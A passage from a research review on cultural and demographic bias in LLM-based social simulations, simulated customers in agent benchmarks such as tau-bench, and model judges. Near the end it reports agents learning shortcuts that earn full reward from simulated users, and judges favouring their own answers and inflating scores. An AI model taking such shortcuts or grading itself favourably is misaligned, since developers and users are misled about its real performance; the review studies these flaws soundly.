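The base models were better at emulation in every case, even though the tuned models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Two of the three tuned models did worse than equal shares. The tuned models were better at estimation, though the two models in the smallest pair were nearly level. Tuning had therefore not erased the models' information about the range of opinion, but it had made them worse at reproducing that range in their answers.

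Tuning also made the simulated groups too different from one another. Across six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people with high incomes, the tuned models' answers differed between groups about twice as much as real people's answers did, while the base models' answers differed about 70% as much. Suchecki and Florès similarly found exaggerated differences between profiles and too little disagreement within each profile.

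Whether tuning helps also depends on how divided people are. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets from surveys and experiments in more than 130 countries and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. It scored models on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common and 100 is a perfect match. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning made the simulations worse on the most divisive questions. Tuning had no net effect at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question.

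Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to different training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people write, so the model has to cover minority views. Reinforcement learning penalises low-scoring answers, which a model can avoid by repeating one that scores well. Using a statistical analysis, they estimate that the loss of variety lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. However, they took the base models' answers from the probabilities assigned to the options, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The comparison therefore combines the effect of tuning with that of the question format, and does not show how well the tuned models would have answered as individuals.

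Researchers can't always use a base model, because the companies with the most capable models don't release their base versions. One alternative is to ask the tuned model what percentage of people would give each answer. Ziaei did this with GPT-4o and then drew individual answers from those percentages. The distributions moved closer to the human ones, and spread retention (the spread of simulated answers divided by the spread of human answers) was almost the same for WEIRD and other countries, at 1.32 and 1.35. But both figures mean that the simulated answers varied considerably more than the human ones. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, the simulated people disagreed about twice as much as real people.

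## What happens when agents act and interact

A model may state a population's opinions accurately but behave unlike its members when simulating one of them. An agent's behaviour also depends on the language of its instructions, its situation, its memory and the other agents, and each of these can add errors that a single survey question doesn't reveal. Not all of these errors are Western biases. To detect a lean towards Western behaviour, a study needs to compare how closely agents match human data from at least two populations. Data from only one population can show that agents behave unlike those people, but not which other population they resemble more.

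### Prompt language and cultural perspective

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared the effect of a prompt's language with the effect of an explicit cultural perspective, such as an instruction to reply as a Turkish person. It tested ten models on 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey, using 11 languages, each paired with one country. Each question had four versions. Three were in the local language and asked for no particular perspective, a human's perspective, or the perspective of a person from the country. The fourth was in English and asked for the country's perspective. Each version was run 12 times, for a total of 332,640 answers.

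Changing the language and asking for a country's perspective both changed the answers, but asking for the perspective brought them closer to those of people in that country. Combining the two worked no better than asking for the perspective in English. An assistant therefore adjusts less towards Turkish values when someone just writes in Turkish than when someone writes in English and asks for a Turkish view.

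Neither method removed the models' lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. These are the four richest of the 11 countries per person, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a country's income predicts how closely it matches a model better than whether it is Western. But the models also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, so they may match these countries partly because the countries' average answers are moderate. Language effects are also hard to isolate, because official translations of the WVS differ in meaning. For example, the English question about casual sex becomes, in Arabic, a question about sex outside a formal relationship such as marriage.

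*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found a clearer effect of language. The researchers gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. One test measures whether the respondent explains people's behaviour by their personality or by their circumstances. The models' answers placed more weight on relationships with other people and on context when the tests were in Chinese, and were more individualist and analytic when they were in English.

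Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, objected that the original study used too few models (two) and too few items (4 to 12 per test). They tested eight newer models, including versions of GPT and ERNIE, with 30 to 60 items per experiment. Language had no overall effect in any of their four main experiments, although it affected a few models in one or two of them. They sent their critique to the journal, which replied that the critique did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

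The critique is weaker than the larger number of models suggests. The original test items were not public, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They also required the models to give reasons for their answers, and requiring reasons strongly affected some ratings in Khan and colleagues' hiring task. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, the prompts in both languages told the models to respond as an average Chinese person. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that an explicit perspective accounts for most of the effect. If that holds here, switching to Chinese should add little, even if language matters when the prompt gives no perspective.

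In Haslett and colleagues' comparison, LLM answers in Chinese remained closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's. So even if the original result holds, a shift in the expected direction doesn't mean that a model's answers in Chinese match those of Chinese people.

### Stated and acted bias

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared models' answers to questions about social groups with the choices the models made when playing members of those groups. They used four scenarios: whether to leave home before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about an opposing candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. They tested each scenario with groups defined by gender, by race and by political ideology, which gave 12 cases.

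In the test of acted bias, the model wrote 100 personas for each group, such as 100 women, and then made the choice as each of them. In the test of stated bias, the model was told that someone had, for example, left home before the flood, and was asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as an option. The score in both tests is the highest rate in any group minus the lowest, so it ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1.

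| Model | Stated bias, average | Acted bias, average | Cases with significant stated bias | Cases with significant acted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.741 | 0.549 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.000 | 0.513 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.549 | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

GPT-4o's stated bias came from a single case, in which it answered "politically liberal" all 500 times when asked who was most likely to join the protest. The bias in its actions was widespread and often extreme. Of the 100 Asian personas, 99 stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American persona joined. Of the 200 conservative personas, 198 chose to become plumbers, while 124 of the 200 liberal ones chose to become astronauts.

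The choices were also inconsistent. About 73% of the personas defined by gender left home before the flood, but only 39% of those defined by ideology did. Real people have both a gender and an ideology, so both figures can't describe the same population, unless the public's mix of ideologies is very different from that of the personas, who were split equally among very conservative, moderate and very liberal. Whichever trait the prompt mentioned seems to have determined the model's decision. This resembles the exaggerated effect of profiles that Suchecki and Florès found in survey answers.

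Acted bias has risen since GPT-3 partly because newer models are more capable. GPT-3's agents mostly made the same choice whatever their persona, so they could show little difference between groups. Stated and acted bias are also less directly comparable than they appear in the table, because the model could answer "unknown" to the question but had to choose when it acted. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared when they added a neutral option.

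Much of the bias in agents' actions also enters before they act, when a model writes their personas. In the flood scenario, the prompt for writing each persona asked how likely that person would be to evacuate. Without this instruction, GPT-4o showed no significant gender or racial bias in its flood decisions. Researchers who have a model write personas may therefore introduce stereotypes at that step, even if the same model answers direct questions about the groups neutrally.

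To compare the results with human behaviour, Li and colleagues reviewed 47 studies and found six predictions that more than one paper supported, including that women evacuate more often than men. GPT-4o's choices matched all six in direction. In the abstract, the researchers call the model's differences "markedly amplified", but they also state that they could not compare the size of these differences with those among humans, because the situations differed too much. Much of the human evidence came from the United States, including a comparison of Trump and Clinton voters before Hurricane Irma. The study therefore suggests that GPT-4o exaggerates the differences between American groups, but it can't show whether agents playing Nigerians or Indians would act like Americans.

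### Emotional reactions to red tape

*Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human data from Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. In earlier experiments, 120 to 150 people in each place had gone through a simulated official procedure, with or without pointless delays and paperwork, while software inferred their emotions from their faces. Ni and colleagues created 200 agents for each place and gave them the same scenario. The agents reported a probability for each emotion.

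One version of the agents had no persona and received the scenario in English. The other had a detailed persona with cultural values based on Hofstede's country scores, and received the scenario in German for Germany, Chinese for mainland China and English for Hong Kong. The main measure compares the three strongest emotions in the simulated data with the three strongest in the human data. It divides the number of emotions that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

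| Model | Germany, no persona | Germany, cultural persona | Mainland China, no persona | Mainland China, cultural persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Germans mainly showed anger, frustration and confusion, while the people in mainland China showed fear, surprise and anger. The two lists contain five different emotions and share only anger, so a model that gave the German answer for China would score 0.20. GPT-5 scored 0.20 for China and matched the Germans almost perfectly. With cultural personas, none of the four models put fear among the three strongest emotions in China.

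This fits a Western lean, and even Qwen, a Chinese model, was closer to Germans than to people in mainland China. Gemini is an exception. Without a persona, it was closer to people in mainland China than to Germans, and a Chinese persona made the match worse. Ni and colleagues could not compare the top three emotions for Hong Kong because people there reacted so little to the red tape.

The study covers a single university scenario. Different teams collected the German and Chinese data, so some of the difference between the two groups of participants may come from how they were measured. Software that detects fear in a face also measures something different from a model's description of how a person would feel. Most people would probably predict anger and frustration at pointless paperwork in any country, so the models may have given a common-sense answer that happened to match the German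 data.

### Conversations between agents

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put agents in chat rooms to find biases that appear over a whole conversation. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invented social roles and then talked in character, in groups of two to eight. The paper describes three biases that together produce societies of agreeable, high-status people.

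The first bias is called social role bias. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, make up 10.4% of the world's workers but between 26.6% and 62.2% of the roles the models invented. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labourers, make up 40.2% of the world's workers but at most 6.4% of the roles. The training text probably contributes to this, since professionals account for 52.2% of mentions of occupations in a large collection of books, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7%.

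The primacy effect is the tendency of topics raised early in a conversation to dominate the rest of it. In one example, an agent mentions a park and the others keep returning to picnics and relaxation there. Keywords from the first seven turns stayed more prominent in the agents' conversations than in human ones. The effect was weaker in two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The agents also showed a positivity bias, using more cheerful language than people did, and their successive remarks were more alike.

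The occupational benchmark covers the whole world, so the social role bias could partly reflect a lean towards rich countries, which have more professionals and fewer farm workers than the world average. Bian and colleagues did not compare the roles with those countries' workforces. The human conversations came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of English chats between paid online workers. If the agents simply behaved like English-speaking people online, they should have matched these chats fairly well, so the primacy and positivity biases are evidence of general unfaithfulness. However, paid chats between strangers are an imperfect record of how people talk.

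*Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024) tested whether discussion makes a group of agents more biased. Agents with male and female names divided up tasks such as repairing computers and managing a sign-in sheet. They proposed an assignment, discussed it for two rounds and then proposed another. On a scale from −1 (every assignment reverses gender stereotypes) to 1 (every assignment follows them), GPT-4's score rose from 0.44 to 0.55 after discussion, while Mistral-7B's rose by only 0.01. But GPT-4 scored 0.70 when it assigned the tasks alone, without playing any of the characters, so the group's assignments were still less stereotyped than the single model's.

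### Collective bias in a naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) removed almost all social content in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*. In the study's naming game, the program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

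All the agents eventually settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. This happened even when the agents had shown no significant preference in their first choice. The favoured letters differed between models.

The researchers traced the origin of this bias using games with only two letters, such as M and Q. The agents' first two choices were split almost evenly between the letters. By the third, agents responded differently to the same pattern of past choices when the letters were swapped. An agent whose memory paired M with Q and then Q with M chose M with probability 0.848. With the letters swapped in its memory, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. An agent that treated the letters alike would have given the same probability both times. Each successful match on the favoured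 letter then made other agents more likely to choose that letter.

The agents were individually unbiased only in that they had no significant preference when their memory was empty. Each already reacted to certain memories in a biased way, which a single-question test would miss. Gan and colleagues had found no studies of bias in agents' memory, and this experiment shows why such studies are needed.

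Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the agents had really developed a convention. They showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game in which players should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing published findings from their training data, and the outcome would look the same either way. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that disguising the game would not rule this out, because a model could still recognise its structure.

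The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They found that every model they asked interpreted the game as having two players. If each pair kept to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Some populations of Llama 3.1 agents also switched from an established letter to another without outside pressure, which is a poor strategy for agents that know the game.

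Data leakage could well explain why the agents coordinate, since the models have learned that they should. It explains the collective bias much less convincingly, because published research gives no reason to prefer M to Q. But a preference for a letter has nothing to do with WEIRD values, and the team did not intend its agents to represent people.

Leakage is a more serious problem in games with well-known human results. In informal tests in 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues prompted models about the ultimatum game, and most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. For decades, that literature mostly described students in industrialised countries. An agent that recalls it will appear to have Western preferences in an economic game, even if it would behave differently in a situation nobody has studied.

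### The bias cascade

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can understand people well and still simulate them badly. Following the sociologist James Coleman, the paper divides a social experiment into steps: a change in conditions affects people's beliefs, the beliefs lead to actions, and the actions combine into a group result. An error at one step can carry over into the next, which the paper calls a bias cascade.

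The first gap is between beliefs and actions:

P(action | condition) = Σ P(action | belief, condition) × P(belief | condition)

A simulation may reproduce people's beliefs (the second factor) but not how they act on them (the first factor). Suppose a new rule raises the share of people who believe cooperating benefits them from 1/4 to 3/4. People cooperate if and only if they believe this, so the cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The simulated agents hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, perhaps because preference tuning has made the model helpful, so the simulation shows no effect of the rule. A researcher who asked the agents only about their beliefs would miss this error.

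A second gap lies between individual actions and the group's result. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again, hoping to match. The first player always repeats their choice. If the second player can't see that choice, they repeat their own, and the pair matches half of the time. If the second player can see it, a human copies it, which raises the match rate to 100%, but a model might choose the opposite, which lowers the rate to 0%.

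In this example, every participant in both groups chooses 1 with probability one half in each round. The average, spread and Wasserstein distance for each participant's choices would all indicate a perfect simulation, even though the effect has the wrong sign. These measures describe each participant's choices separately, so they cannot detect an error in how one person's choice depends on another's.

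To see how common such failures are, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 30 classic experiments on subjects such as punishment, reputation and the spread of behaviour through networks. In the first of two tests, a model read a description of each experiment and predicted whether the change in conditions would raise or lower the outcome. In the second, agents went through the experiment, usually over several rounds, and the researchers calculated the effect from the agents' actions. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so random guessing would give about 0.

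The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. These scores differ from its accuracy, which was 92.0% for prediction and 66.0% for simulation. Another 20.7% of its simulations showed an effect in the wrong direction, and the rest showed no effect. All eight models scored higher on prediction than on simulation, where the lowest score was 0.140. Because the experiments are well known, the models may have memorized some of the results they predicted.

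In one experiment, people read an online comment that already had an upvote or had none. People are more likely to approve of a comment that someone else has approved of, and the model predicted this correctly. But in the simulation, all 12 readers upvoted the comment in every condition, even when it started with a downvote.

Among people, a new behaviour had spread further in clustered networks, where a person's contacts also know one another, than in random ones. One simulation did not reproduce this result. In both networks, half of the agents who heard about the behaviour adopted it. But in the clustered network, the agents who linked the groups did not adopt it, so only 8 of 14 agents heard about it, compared with all 14 in the random network. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue more generally that the rules for who sees what,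 and when, can determine the outcome as much as the agents do. Believable conversations between agents are therefore weak evidence that a simulation works.

Failures became more common as the number of steps between the change and the outcome grew. Averaging the published results for each experiment gives a simulation score of about 0.5 for the shortest chains of cause and effect, 0.3 for those in between and 0.1 for the longest. This supports the idea of a cascade, but the researchers themselves judged how long each chain was. There were also exceptions, such as an experiment on group problem-solving with one of the longest chains, where the models always got the direction right.

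A simple program with fixed rules scored 0.853 in the simulated environments, so the environments themselves were not the obstacle, although GLM-5.3 had written the rules with full information about how the environments worked. Giving the agents the model's own prediction, whether correct or incorrect, raised the simulation score only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be chance. Rewording the general instruction to play a role had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593. That range is almost as wide as the gap between prediction and simulation, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompt. But even with the best wording, the simulations scored well below the predictions.

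### Which populations supplied the human benchmarks

Many of the 30 original experiments took place at Western universities. The punishment experiment, for example, used students in Zurich, and the one on managing a shared resource used students in Indiana. If models behaved like WEIRD people, they should have done well on this benchmark. A Western skew therefore can't explain their poor scores, which suggest that agents also fail to reproduce the behaviour of the populations they are supposed to resemble most.

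| Study | Source of the human benchmark | Can it detect a Western skew? |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | Survey respondents in 11 countries | Yes, in survey answers |
| Li and colleagues | Published studies, many of them American | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Participants in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China | Yes, but for one scenario |
| Bian and colleagues | World employment figures and English chats | No |
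| Flint Ashery and colleagues | None for the collective bias | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | One classic study for each of 30 effects, many of them Western | No |

Even when a study covers several populations, a difference in accuracy between them may not be a cultural bias. Ni and colleagues also measured how often emotions differed significantly between agents who faced red tape and a control group. With cultural personas, Gemini 3 Pro got the best possible score for Hong Kong and the worst of the four models for Germany. Its agents showed no significant reaction in either place, which matched Hong Kong only because people there hardly reacted. A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that Gemini understood Hong Kong better than Germany.

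A clearer test would use a change that has opposite effects in two populations, such as raising cooperation in a Western country and lowering it in a non-Western one. Agents with a Western skew would show the Western effect when simulating people from either country. Agents that always cooperate would show no effect for either, and agents whose errors vary at random would show no consistent pattern.

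## Bias from simulated users and model judges in tests of agents

Developers often test an agent with simulated customers before real ones use it. One language model plays the customer, the agent tries to do what this simulated user asks, and a program or another model grades the result. The results can be wrong because the simulated user may behave unlike the people the agent will serve, and the grader's criteria may differ from those people's criteria.

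### How a simulated customer can mislead a developer

τ-bench is a widely used set of customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, the simulated user has private instructions to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the user wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent can't see these instructions. It has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order, follow the shop's rules and change the database. A program then checks that the database is in the correct final state and that the agent has given the customer any information they needed.

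An agent's real success rate depends on its customers:

success rate = Σ P(success | type of customer) × P(type of customer)

In a hypothetical shop, half the customers give every detail at once and the other half write only a few words at a time. Agent A relies on customers to supply the details, while agent B asks for whatever is missing.

| Agent | Detailed customers | Terse customers | All customers | Simulated user who gives every detail |
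|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

The developer sees only the last column and chooses A, although B would serve more people. The developer then keeps any change that raises the simulated score, even one that gains 2 points with detailed customers and loses 10 with terse ones. If the terse customers mostly share a country, age group or dialect, the loss falls mainly on that group.

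Simulated users tend to resemble customers who write detailed messages. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, mostly English speakers in the United States, who played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

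### "Lost in Simulation"

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They used the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

They first changed only the model that played the user. Over all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who saw a nine-point difference between two agents would probably consider one of them clearly better. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) later found a similar effect with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score on 375 tasks ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across seven user models.

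To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o play both agent and user five times on each task. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% by design. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of the tasks. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The study had about 340 participants, with about 40 in each of nine groups except the oldest AAVE group, which had 22.

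The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, so the simulation was about 5 points too optimistic on average. The errors were larger at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The study's calibration error averages the size of these gaps, whatever their direction:

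calibration error = Σ w_i × |human success rate_i − simulated success rate_i|

Here w_i is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i. For Americans, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks in the 0% group were therefore merely difficult, and the agent would probably have done better on them if tested again with the same simulated user. Chance failures can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, but that result comes from only three tasks.

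| Group | Age | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
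| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The clearest difference is between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated rate of 50% was almost exactly right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The gap widened with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The study can't show whether dialect itself caused the gap, because the two groups also differed by race.

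The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out real ones. With about 160 conversations per group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, and the three non-Western groups were 3 to 6 points below young speakers of Standard American English. The calibration errors are also hard to compare, because each group had about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty and chance alone could produce an error of 5 to 8 points. The results therefore do not show whether simulated users represent Kenyans less well than Americans.

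Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but in 24.5% of the failures with people, where the user was more often responsible. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and do too little to help customers who misread or forget part of a request.

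Changing the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Limiting the simulated user's politeness reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but increased it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points. An Indian name and city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but the average simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% measured with real Indian users.

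GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer agents are much more capable, so the success rates are out of date. The gaps between groups may also have changed.

### Training against a simulated customer

Developers also use simulated users in reinforcement learning, where an agent practises many conversations and receives a reward when it completes the task. Jain and Sandhu show how this could teach the agent bad habits. They found that simulated users violated their own instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations, most often by giving information before the agent had asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but in successful conversations with such users, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked fewer questions. In training, it would receive the full reward even when it skipped those steps, and might then fail to question a real customer who doesn't volunteer the information.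 Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to confirm this.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent adapted too closely to its simulated user. The agent kept scoring well with the model that played the customer in training, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's scores rose and then fell as training continued. This happened at a low temperature, and raising the temperature reduced the problem.

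A more realistic simulator may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one trained on human conversations to show 13 realistic kinds of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models that neither group had encountered in training, but the test did not include human users. Making simulated users less forthcoming isn't enough by itself. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with users whose replies were partly withheld served uninformative users no better than agents trained with fully informative users. The missing information was often what the agent needed to earn its reward, so the agent may have had little to learn from.

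### What model judges favour

A program can check a database, but it cannot assess whether an apology sounded sincere. Developers use a model judge for such questions, giving it criteria for scoring an answer or choosing between two. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews research on biases in these judges. They may favour an answer because of its position, length or emotional tone, because others are said to prefer it, or because they wrote it.

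This last bias, self-preference, is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may in fact be better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. In this test of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

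The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the models' names, so hiding the names is not a remedy. Removing the detailed criteria did not weaken the bias either. The judges therefore seem to favour a familiar kind of text. If so, judges that lean towards individualist answers may also reward that lean in other models, although these medical tests did not measure values. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem when models reword test questions. The more questions a model reworded, the more often it was confident that the original answer still fitted its own version when the other models agreed that it did not.

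Model judges can also rate agents more generously than users do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey as the human customers. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again than the customers did.

The automatic check in τ-bench did not match customers' opinions either. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were failures or only partial successes. But customers aren't always the better judges, because they can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record or broke the shop's rules.

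### Whether judges agree less with non-Western raters

The evidence on this is thin, partly because researchers usually check judges against a single group of people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, tested 54 judges against North American annotators. The choice of group can make a large difference even when nationality doesn't differ. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the same judge's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and at 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings.

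In an early study, *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people from several countries label the same memes as hateful or not. Labels from five models matched the American labels most closely, even when the memes and prompts were in another country's main language.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with newer models. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale, on questions such as how appealing something was. Six model judges were on average 1.37 points from the American ratings and 1.03 from the Chinese ones. For images of Chinese subjects, the distances were 1.83 and 0.94. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they came closer to whichever group was more generous. A lenient judge can therefore appear to favour a culture. The result does not show that judges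 generally have Chinese tastes, because the researchers had chosen many of the images for the disagreement between the two groups. Some of the difference remained after prompts told the judges to answer as Americans.

Results from Africa also vary. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five communities to score how well illustrated AI-written stories fitted their own culture. The scores of five model judges correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with those of Luo raters in Kenya and at 0.67 to 0.80 with those of Hausa raters in Nigeria. No judge's scores correlated reliably with those of the AmaXhosa raters in South Africa. For Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. The study had no Western comparison group, and the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese while the others were in English.

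Language may explain some of these differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews mixed results, which are often worse for languages with little training text. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), agreement between model judges and people was 0.65 for Swahili and 0.98 for Catalan and Belarusian, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) also found weaker agreement for Igbo, but strong agreement for Arabic and Turkish. This pattern fits a shortage of training text better than a simple divide between Western and other countries.

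The evidence is stronger for differences by race and education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness from 23 open models with human ratings. Without a persona, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ones. However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent lean towards any demographic group. How much people disagreed with each other predicted a model's agreement with them much better than demographics did.

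Agreement among model judges doesn't show that they rate answers as people do. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on the quality of the answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria. On those two criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with people.

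### When judgements become training data

A judge's scores can also serve as training data, as when Starling's developers used rankings by GPT-4. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's cultural bias then carries over into the next round of training.

Suppose users are evenly split between wanting direct advice and wanting advice that defers to the family, but the judge picks direct advice 60% of the time. Under the preference-tuning formula with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of direct advice by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A model that starts with an even split would give direct advice 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five, although the users' preferences had not changed. If the same judge also grades the tests, every new version scores better than the last, so the developer sees improvement even though the model less often gives half of its users the kind of advice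 they want.

The loop could strengthen if the developer built the next judge from the tuned model. Developers also use human rankings and tasks with checkable answers, which should weaken the loop. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different judges for training and testing. This helps reveal when a model has learned to score well with one particular judge, but it won't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

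### The case for simulation, and better checks

Simulation is much cheaper than testing with people. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, running one capable open model as the user cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, so 64,000 training conversations would cost about $1,100. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to complete four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, people would need about 10,000 hours for the same number of conversations. Developers can also test two versions of an agent with the same simulated customer, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

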